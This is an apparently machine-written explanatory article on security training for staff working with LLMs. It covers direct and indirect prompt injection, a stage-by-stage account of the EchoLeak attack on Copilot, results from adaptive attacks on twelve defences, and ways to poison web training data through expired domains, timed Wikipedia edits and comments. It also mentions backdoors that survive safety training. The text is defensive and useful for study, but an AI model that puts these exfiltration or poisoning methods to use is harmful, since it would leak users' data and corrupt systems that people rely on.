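# Cybersecurity training for staff who work with large language models

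## How do attacks on AI systems differ from other cyberattacks?

Cybersecurity training for staff who work with large language models teaches employees how attackers manipulate, corrupt or copy AI systems, and what people in different jobs can do about it. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in response to text. Organisations build LLMs into customer-service chatbots, search tools and programming assistants. They also build agents, which are LLMs connected to tools that let them send mail, run code or change files. Ordinary security courses cover passwords, phishing and software updates, which all still matter for LLMs. But these courses leave gaps, because some attacks work through the text a model reads or the data it learned from, and need no break-in.

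The research behind such training is older than chatbots. Adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, goes back at least to 2006, when researchers showed that an attacker could mislead a computer worm detector by planting material in the data it learned from. A similar attack on spam filters followed in 2008. Both dates come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as AI 100-2.

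### One request through a company chatbot

Suppose an employee types into the company's chatbot: "What does our contract with the printing firm say about late delivery? Mail Anna a summary."

The application combines that request with other text before passing it to the model. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before any user input. It then searches a store of company documents, finds the contract and some old emails, and adds their text, a step called retrieval. The system prompt, request and documents together form the context, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. The model produces new text from the context using its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Here the new text is a tool call, a short structured passage with the name of the mail program, Anna's address and the message. Ordinary code in the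 application reads the passage, sends the mail, and adds the mail program's confirmation to the context. The model then runs again and produces the answer that appears on the employee's screen.

Attackers can target an AI system at nearly every step. Anyone with access to a chatbot can type instructions meant to override its system prompt, an attack called direct prompt injection. They can also type queries that get the chatbot to reveal the system prompt. Vassilev and colleagues report an experiment in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets.

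An attacker does not need to be a user to reach the model through documents. The company's document store may contain a contract written by a printing firm, or text from anyone who has ever mailed the company. Hiding instructions in such material is called indirect prompt injection, and the likely victim is the employee who asked an innocent question. Tools create the same risk, because a web page that an agent fetches also enters the model's context. The model may also have had a fault before the company bought it, if someone tampered with its training data or the model file.

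A language model's answer does harm when the application relies on it too much. Martin R's 2023 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Thinking about the security of AI systems*, described MathGPT, a tool that turned plain-language questions into code for calculations. A security researcher worked out that the tool evaluated users' text as code. The researcher used this to get into the system that hosted it and extract a secret key, then disclosed the attack.

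### Where an LLM departs from ordinary software

An LLM receives instructions and data in one stream of text. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of LLM applications to this fact and compare the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form that expects, say, a name. Programmers can defend well against SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. LLMs have no separate channel for instructions. Developers can mark off untrusted text or train the model to give the system prompt more weight, and both help, but the instructions and the untrusted text still reach the model in the same context.

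Flaws in an LLM's behaviour are also often harder to repair than flaws in ordinary software. In March 2023 security researchers found a critical fault in MLflow, a program for managing machine-learning projects, which let a remote attacker read any file on the machine that ran it. A fix came quickly, and users closed the hole by installing the new version. An LLM's behaviour often has no faulty line of code to correct, because it comes from a very large set of learned numbers, called weights. *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from the French cybersecurity authority ANSSI and partner agencies in 18 other countries, warns that this opacity makes it harder to find the root cause of an error and to investigate an incident. Buyers also cannot audit weights the way they can often audit open-source code. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a backdoor, hidden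 behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, survived later safety training.

The remaining options are to retrain the model or to restrict it with rules that do not depend on it. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European telecommunications standards body, requires developers to have contingency plans for cases where they cannot provide an update. It also says they should treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat the security tests. However, much of what goes wrong around LLMs comes from ordinary flaws like the one in MathGPT.

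An attacker who takes the file containing a model's weights can run the model, much as with any stolen program. But an attacker can also collect enough of the model's answers to learn about it or train another model on them. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack by Carlini and others that used only queries to commercial LLMs to recover the width of the models' internal representation and one layer of their weights. That is a small part of a model, and it does not show that queries can rebuild the whole file. Such attacks are awkward to defend against because the attacker uses the same access as customers. ETSI therefore requires developers who offer outside access to apply controls against them, such as a limit on the rate of queries.

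Finally, defences for LLMs stop attacks only some of the time. Cryptographers can prove, under stated conditions, that certain methods are secure. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no such proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, and that developers adopt most defences because they appear to work in practice. A theoretical result also shows that if a model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt exists that will trigger it.

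If a filter stops 99% of injected instructions and an attacker makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The true figure could be higher or lower because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from their failures, and defenders can block an account after repeated attempts. Still, a 99% success rate would be good for a spam filter but is poor protection for an agent that can move money.

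Conventional security also has many imperfect defences, such as spam filters. But a programmer can usually fix a known hole in ordinary software permanently, whereas ETSI tells operators of AI systems to expect more risk to remain after they have applied their controls. It therefore makes sense to limit what a deceived model can do. In the announcement of the latest guidance from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2026), a non-profit foundation, Steve Wilson, who founded its LLM project, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled and putting enforceable controls around what it can access, decide and do.

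### What stays conventional

The table sets two familiar threats beside three that are specific to AI.

| Threat | Entry point | Damage | Signs | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Phishing mail, reused password | Everything the account can open | Logins at odd hours or from odd places | Reset the password, end open sessions, add a second login factor |
| Unpatched server | Known flaw in software that the attacker can reach | Files and services on the machine | Vulnerability scans, strange log entries | Install the update; rebuild the machine if an intruder got in |
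| Prompt injection | Any text in the context | Data and tools within the model's reach | Actions nobody asked for, or no visible sign | Remove the text, cut permissions, add filters; the underlying weakness remains |
| Data poisoning | Training data | Reliability of the answers, sometimes only when a trigger is present | Changed behaviour in tests, usually after training if at all | Trace and remove the data, then retrain or return to an earlier version |
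| Model extraction | The normal query interface | The developer's investment and trade secrets | Unusual volume or pattern of queries | Limit queries, block accounts; nobody can recall the copy |

AI systems face AI-specific threats in addition to conventional ones. ANSSI and its partners hold that AI systems face the same threats as any other information system, and call an attack on the hosting infrastructure plausible and critical. An attacker with an administrator's stolen password can read the conversations, rewrite the system prompt or steal the model's weights without needing a clever prompt.

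Carelessly set access rights can cause harm even without an attacker. If the chatbot's document store includes the payroll folder and the application does not check who is asking, an employee can learn a colleague's salary just by asking the chatbot. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access needed for its task. Security staff taught this principle long before LLMs existed.

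Martin R used real incidents to make a similar argument. In December 2022, attackers uploaded malicious files to a public library of Python software under the name of a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for machine learning. Installation programs normally gave the public library precedence over PyTorch's own, so many users installed the malicious version, which extracted sensitive information from their machines. The victims were AI developers, but the same trick works on any programmer, and the usual precautions protect against it. His examples are now more than three years old and the products have changed, but his argument has held up well. A course on prompt injection therefore can't replace the basic cybersecurity course.

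### Attacks on AI and attacks that use AI

Attacks on AI systems are a separate subject from attacks that use AI, such as a deepfake phone call in which software imitates a manager's voice to get a payment released. In that call, AI is the attacker's tool and the target is a person. ANSSI and its partners make the same distinction. They acknowledge that AI already helps criminals with phishing, vulnerability searches and malicious code, but set those uses aside to analyse the security of AI systems themselves.

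An awareness course can easily group deepfake calls and hidden instructions to chatbots under "AI threats" and so teach employees the wrong response. An employee who receives a deepfake call from a supposed manager should hang up and ring the manager back on a known number. This doesn't help when a supplier's contract contains a hidden instruction, because nobody is being impersonated and the employee may notice nothing odd. Protection then depends mostly on what the chatbot has permission to do, and on somebody reporting that it sent an email nobody requested.

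Some attacks are hard to classify. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past the restrictions on its output, is an attack on AI, but the person behind it may want the output for a phishing campaign. Attackers and testers can also use one model to write jailbreaks for another, and Vassilev and colleagues describe several methods for this. For training purposes, it is enough to ask which system or person has to withstand the attack.

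### Two ways of sorting the threats

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev et al., March 2025) classifies each attack by the kind of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, the class that includes LLMs, the four goals are to make the system unavailable, make it produce wrong or manipulated results, obtain private information, and enable misuse. The capabilities are forms of access. An attacker may control some of the training data, send queries, alter material the model will read, or change the model itself.

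This makes the taxonomy useful for working out which attacks a given attacker could carry out. The printing firm in the earlier example can alter a document that the chatbot reads but not the training data, so it could attempt indirect prompt injection but not data poisoning. The taxonomy's index lists indirect prompt injection under three goals: loss of availability, manipulated results and loss of privacy. Each attack has its own code (indirect prompt injection is NISTAML.015), so a test report and a training module can refer to the same attack. In his presentation of the edition, Vassilev listed curriculum development in higher education as one use of the index.

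The taxonomy has two gaps that matter to a trainer. It leaves conventional attacks to other taxonomies and, by design, gives no advice on how organisations should weigh the risks.

For an order of priority one can turn to OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, whose third version appeared in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, gives the ten entries in this order:

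1. Prompt injection
2. Sensitive information disclosure
3. Excessive agency (more functions, permissions or autonomy than the system needs)
4. Supply chain risks, including third-party models and training data
5. Data and model poisoning
6. Unbounded consumption (use without limits, which can run up costs or block the service)
7. Misinformation
8. Hidden context exposure (system prompts and other material not meant for users)
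9. Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in the technology behind retrieval and AI memory)
10. Improper output handling

Earlier versions of OWASP's top ten were based on practitioners' judgement. For this version, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to sort, Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company. Prompt injection is first on the list, but it would not make the top ten on incident records alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The article quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

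That may well be right, but the public record would look the same if injection were rarer than practitioners fear, so its first-place ranking is best read as expert opinion. The evidence is stronger for sensitive information disclosure, where Infosecurity Magazine reports that opinion and incidents closely match. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that backs the project, claims that the two agree most clearly on excessive agency.

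The OWASP Top 10 suits people who build or buy an application and must decide what to look at first, but it is less suitable as an outline for a course. It includes misinformation, which a model can produce without an attacker. Model theft lost its own entry in the 2025 edition, as Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* records, and model cloning now comes under unbounded consumption. A trainer who copied the ten headings could therefore easily overlook the people who guard the weights. Autonomous agents have had a separate OWASP list since December 2025.

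### Four groups of staff

Neither scheme sorts the people. For that, ETSI defines four groups that between them cover an organisation's staff:

- Developers create or adapt an AI model or system.
- System operators deploy it within their infrastructure or maintain it.
- Data custodians control the permissions and the integrity of the data it uses, and set the policies for that data.
- End-users are the employees and consumers who use it for any purpose.

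The standard has a fifth category, affected entities, for people and technologies outside these groups.

One organisation or person can hold several of these roles. In the chatbot example, the employee who asked about the contract is an end-user, the IT department that runs the chatbot is the system operator, and whoever decides which folders go into the document store is the data custodian. The supplier of the model is a developer. The company may be one too, because ETSI's definition includes anyone who adapts a system, and a firm arguably does that when it writes its own system prompt and connects its own mail program. Many firms that see themselves only as customers of an AI supplier will therefore have staff in all four groups.

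## How does prompt injection work, and what can staff do about it?

Prompt injection concerns staff in all four of ETSI's groups. An end-user who asks a chatbot to read a document may be the victim, while the work of developers, system operators and data custodians determines how much damage the injected instructions can do.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might type text that overrides a car dealer's instructions to its chatbot and gets the bot to offer a huge discount. Attacks took this form in September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection. In indirect injection, which emerged in 2023, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or calendar invitation that someone's assistant reads. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) that a single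 planted page can affect everyone whose assistant fetches it.

People often cannot see the planted text. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint found such text on public websites. Some of it was shrunk to a single pixel or made almost transparent, and some was placed in comments and metadata, which a browser does not display. Brodt and colleagues note that instructions can also be hidden in characters that a model reads but many programs do not show, or encoded in images or sound.

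Many of the planted instructions that Google found were pranks or attempts to promote a website, but some were meant to steal access keys or delete files. Google scanned a public web archive and found a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure does not measure how common pages with such instructions are, and neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

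Jailbreaks, which get a model past its restrictions, are a different attack. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, separate the two attacks by whose wishes the attacker defeats. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user. (Direct injection sits awkwardly between them, and people often use the terms interchangeably.)

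The difference matters because an injection may not need a jailbreak. Emailing a file is a normal task for an assistant, so a model that reliably refuses to explain how to build a bomb may still follow a planted request to email a file it shouldn't share.

### EchoLeak, stage by stage

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the company Aim Security, built a working attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office programs. They reported it privately to Microsoft and later published it as EchoLeak. Its number in the public register of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack, which went through four stages:

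1. **Untrusted mail.** The attacker sends an employee an email with no attachment and no malware. Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email was phrased like an ordinary request to a colleague and got past it.
2. **Retrieval.** Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches the employee's mail and files, and the attacker's email enters the context beside confidential material.
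3. **Obedience.** The model follows the instructions in the email and writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but its filter missed the format that the attacker chose.
4. **Data leaving.** The employee's program treats the address as a picture and tries to load it, which sends the details out. A rule allowed pictures only from approved domains, so the attack went through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

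Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click a link, although they did have to use Copilot.

The employee could have found the email in the inbox, but it looked like normal business correspondence. The answer might have contained what looked like a broken picture or link. The email told the model not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer led back to the sender. Only someone watching the network traffic could have seen the request that carried the data out, and even they would have seen it go to a Microsoft address.

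A similar attack called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to a Gmail account, and it left even fewer visible traces. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the research agent on the provider's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers.

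Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The attack worked on a real product, but Microsoft reported no known use of it against customers. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers in May 2025, before EchoLeak was made public in June. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks that he and others had already seen in a dozen products.

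No awareness course would have enabled the employee to stop this attack. Whoever configured Copilot had more control over this risk, because the attack depended on mail from strangers sharing a context with internal files. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's patches reportedly added options to keep outside communications away from Copilot in certain settings. Using these options makes Copilot less useful, since it may miss a relevant message from a customer.

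### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

Vassilev and colleagues compared prompt injection to SQL injection because both mix instructions with untrusted data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C accepts that resemblance but calls the comparison dangerous because of what it implies about the remedy.

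A parameterised query prevents SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately to a database engine that treats them differently. An LLM does not distinguish instructions from data in this way, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. In David C's view, marking text as data, training the model to favour the system prompt and scanning for suspicious phrases all impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

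He says that many security professionals with experience of web applications misunderstand this. Someone who has spent years fixing SQL injection flaws will naturally look for an equivalent of the parameterised query, and may mistake a filter or a set of delimiters for one.

David C describes the LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with lower privileges tricks into using its high privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary programs, but he argues that an LLM will remain confusable. Designers should therefore ask what would happen if an attacker had direct access to the model's tools. If the organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for an LLM.

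Brodt and colleagues describe two more differences between SQL injection and prompt injection. SQL injection mostly harms the database, while prompt injection can affect anything the application has access to. SQL injection also produces the same result each time, but a planted instruction that fails today may work tomorrow on the same model.

David C bases his argument on how current LLMs work and does not claim to have proved that no remedy will ever exist. He writes that there is a "good chance" nobody will mitigate prompt injection the way programmers have mitigated SQL injection. He fears that AI will repeat the history of SQL injection, which became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting against it.

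### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Filters and delimiters do not reliably hold up against a determined attacker. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against this kind of attacker. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. But such defences are usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks, or a standard attack program not adapted to the defence.

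Nasr and colleagues instead let the attacker adapt. Their automated attacks proposed texts, scored how close each came to success, and revised the best ones. In one version, an LLM learned from rewards to write better attacks. In another, an LLM rewrote the most promising texts over many generations. A third version used calculations on the model's internals. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

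| Defence | How it works | Result of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the context with delimiters | Over 95% success |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against jailbreaks | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Success in every case tested |
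| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Tests whether the text distracts a model from a secret task | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

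Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a fixed list of attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. The human participants broke every defence they faced. The search program succeeded in 69% of a selected subset of scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

Many of the successful texts presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required, such as a check under company policy, without telling the model to ignore anything. A detector can hardly flag such text without also flagging a lot of genuine business mail, and an employee would do no better. A training slide that shows only crude "ignore previous instructions" attacks therefore teaches people to look for the wrong thing.

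The test was deliberately hard on the defences. The attackers had ample computing power, and when they attacked a detector they could see how suspicious it rated each attempt. Someone who sends a company a planted instruction usually gets no such feedback. The rates also come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Given these results, a buyer should ask a supplier who attacked the product, whether the attackers could adapt and how many attempts they had. David C advises being wary of any product whose makers claim it can "stop" prompt injection.

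*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested defences against direct injection. The researchers put three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker make ten attempts per round to extract them. Input filters, security rules in the prompt and similar methods all failed between rounds 39 and 277. The one defence that held was an output filter, ordinary code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. It let nothing through in 15,000 attempts.

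One reason for caution is that several of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells such testing. Another is that their scoring counted only literal copies of the secrets and the prompt, so an answer that gave a secret in coded form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. It is safer to keep passwords out of system prompts, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

### How often attacks succeed on current models

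*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a large public competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

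Newer figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe tests of a new model. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks from a later round of the Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Meta's Muse Spark was the most robust model not made by Anthropic, with attackers succeeding 16.5% of the time when given 15 attempts.

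Anthropic ran this comparison itself and has an interest in the result, although Gray Swan built the test with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government centre and several developers. Buyers cannot easily make the comparison from the developers' own documents. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered prompt injection only in a section on known attacks against connectors, which link a model to other services.

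Results also depend on what the model is doing. Anthropic tested browser use with material from professional attackers, making ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without safeguards, at least one attempt succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 71 against Mythos 5, another Anthropic model. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attempt succeeded against either model. But in a coding test with up to 200 attempts per scenario, attacks still succeeded against Opus 5 in 4 of 40 scenarios after Anthropic had added detectors. A model's attack success rate is therefore of little use to a company unless it knows which product, tools and safeguards the rate covers.

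### What repeated attempts add up to

If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each injection attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). To keep that chance below 5% over 1,000 attempts, a defence would have to limit the success rate per attempt to about 1 in 20,000.

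The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't help predict the next, and that every attempt has the same *p*. Real attempts meet neither condition. The table compares the formula with measurements from Anthropic's July card and two press reports on earlier cards: The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a VentureBeat article on Claude Opus 4.6.

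| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding, no safeguards | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |

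The formula gives too high a figure every time, probably because it applies one average rate to both easy and hard targets. Suppose that half of a company's assistants resist an attack completely and each attempt on the others has a 2% chance of success. The average success rate is 1%, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen assistant succeeds is only 43%.

Variety among the attacks also matters, because rewordings of one idea are not independent tests. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of successful attacks may be the same attack repeated many times.

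An attacker who learns can also succeed more often than the formula predicts. Deep and colleagues saw long runs of attempts that extracted almost nothing, followed by a sudden breakthrough, so a success rate from the early rounds would have been badly misleading. The formula is useful for teaching why a small percentage is not reassuring, but it is unreliable for forecasting a company's losses.

### Designs that limit the damage

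Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple way to spot applications where a successful injection could do serious damage. A system can leak data when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. EchoLeak had all three, and so does the company chatbot that reads the printing firm's contract and mails a summary. Removing any one of the three would block the data theft.

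Meta's Rule of Two, which the company published in October 2025, turns a similar idea into a limit. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties unless a person supervises it or there is some other reliable check:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's, which covers only ways to send data out, because an agent can also do harm without leaking anything, for example by deleting files. Limiting an agent to two of the three properties doesn't guarantee that it is safe. An agent that reads untrusted web pages and can post on the company's public account could embarrass the company, even if it handles no private data.

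David C recommends another rule, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When an LLM processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company would not let a random sender search its payroll folder, so an LLM reading that sender's mail should not be able to search it either.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, each of which gives up some usefulness or leaves some risk.

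| Pattern | How it works | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It cannot discuss or act on what comes back |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads untrusted text | It cannot change the plan; planted text can still alter the content of a message |
| Map-reduce | Separate models without tools read one document each and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It suits only tasks that split up this way; a document can still cause a wrong answer about itself |
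| Dual LLM | A model with tools never sees untrusted text; a second model without tools reads it, and ordinary software passes on the result | The model in charge cannot respond to what the text contains |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and the program then handles the untrusted text | Planted text can still alter the content of a message |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | The answer cannot take account of details in the request |

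If the employee asked the chatbot to find the printing contract and email Anna a summary, plan then execute would make the model first commit to finding the contract, summarising it and sending one email to Anna. If the contract contained an instruction to send the payroll file to a stranger, the application would block it because the plan has no such step. The printing firm could still include an instruction that makes the summary misstate the penalty for late delivery. The employee could also no longer ask the chatbot to read the morning's mail and deal with whatever is urgent, because the plan would have to depend on what is in the mail.

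Developers have to apply these patterns to the whole conversation. Brodt and colleagues describe an attack that gets around the plan-then-execute pattern by leaving a conditional instruction in the conversation. The instruction takes effect later, for example when the user says thanks and the model starts work again.

### Can design contain the problem?

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues believe that careful design may keep an agent secure even when its model is vulnerable, while David C holds that prompt injection will remain a residual risk. Their positions overlap, since David C also points readers to the design patterns and wants safeguards that do not depend on the LLM. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with the current kind of language model.

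The case for design therefore depends on how narrow a task the organisation will accept, and it is strong for a narrow one. If an agent has no tool for making payments, an attacker cannot use it to make one, however many times they try.

But system design does little to prevent false or biased answers. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs, in which an applicant hides text telling the model to approve the application. The applicant gets the interview even if the system has no tools and leaks no data. Restricting the model's output to a score would not help, because the score is what the applicant wants to change. Someone has to read the CV, or the company has to accept that some scores will be wrong.

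Some observers put more hope in better models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its title on Anthropic's browser test, in which no attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, but it also notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero out of 129 is a very good result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2%. The safeguards also explain much of the result, since Mythos 5 failed in more than half of the scenarios without them and in none with them. They consist of detectors and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, and Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors by adapting their attacks to them.

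This evidence fits the view of security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), who argues in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing the attack is impossible in general but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. An organisation can reduce incidents with a better model and good filters, but for anything that must not happen even once, it should use permissions that the model cannot change.

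### The decisions that belong to people

Data custodians decide which sources an assistant may read, and for each source they should ask who can write to it. Without a good reason, a folder that only the legal department can edit should not enter the same context as a shared mailbox that anyone can write to. Custodians should also ask who can write to document stores, because an attacker can plant material there long before anyone asks the assistant about it. End-users make the same decision whenever they connect a mailbox to an assistant or ask it to summarise an unfamiliar website. They need to know which combinations of sources the company allows, but they do not need to judge whether the text contains an attack.

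System operators decide **what the assistant may send** and to whom. A chatbot that only needs to email colleagues should not be able to email anyone else. Operators should also check whether the application loads external images and links, because EchoLeak sent data out through an image in an answer. Where an action needs a person's approval, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded approvers may let unsafe actions through.

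Everyone needs to know **what to report**. End-users should watch for actions that nobody requested, an answer that switches to a different task, and unexpected links or broken pictures. Most broken pictures are harmless, so the security team must accept many false alarms. The employee should save the conversation, note which document or page the assistant had read, and not run the request again, since that could send the data out a second time.

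Operators cannot rely on these reports, because a well-made attack may have no effect that the user can see. David C advises them to log enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He suggests watching especially for failed tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a series of failures may be the security team's first warning.

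## How do poisoned data and tampered components get into an AI system?

Prompt injection reaches a model through text it reads while someone is using it. Attackers can also act earlier, by changing the data a model learns from, the documents and notes an application keeps for it, or the software around it. The staff who could stop these attacks mostly collect data or install software, and some never use the finished chatbot.

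### Where data enters

Developers usually train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous collection of text, most of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a much smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. The weights then stay fixed, but the application keeps adding documents from its store to the context. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes they save in one session and load in later ones.

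| Way in | What an attacker needs | Who handles the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text for pretraining | A way to put text on pages that the developer's crawler collects | Developers and data custodians at the model's supplier |
| Fine-tuning examples | A way to contribute examples, for instance as a contractor or as a customer whose conversations the company reuses | Data custodians and developers, often at the company that uses the model |
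| Document store | Permission to write to a folder, mailbox or website that feeds the store | The data custodian, and every employee who can add files |
| Agent memory | One chance to get text into a session in which the agent saves notes | The system operator, who sets what the agent may save, and the end-user, if the product lets them read and delete notes |

Most companies buy a pretrained model, so they can do little about poisoned web text beyond asking the supplier where its data came from. They usually control the fine-tuning examples, document store and memory.

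### Planting text on the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two ways to plant material in training data without breaking into any system. One exploits datasets that are distributed as a list of web addresses, which each user downloads separately. The pages can change while the list stays the same for years, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and put new content at the old address. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, at about $60.

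The second way suits sites such as Wikipedia, where an attacker can make an edit but cannot keep it in place. Wikipedia's official snapshots copy articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when an article will be copied and edit it just before. The snapshot then keeps the change even if editors soon undo it on the site.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined a cheaper way to poison training data, which is to post comments on web pages. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages in a sample from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. Their text-extraction software kept 72% of planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the usual filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to comment on roughly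 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated tools.

The researchers worked on saved copies of web pages and posted nothing online. Their estimate assumes that an attacker could post on every page with comments, so moderators and spam filters would lower the true figure. They also tested advertisements, which did not work because the text that crawlers extract leaves out an advert's main content.

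### The 250-document study

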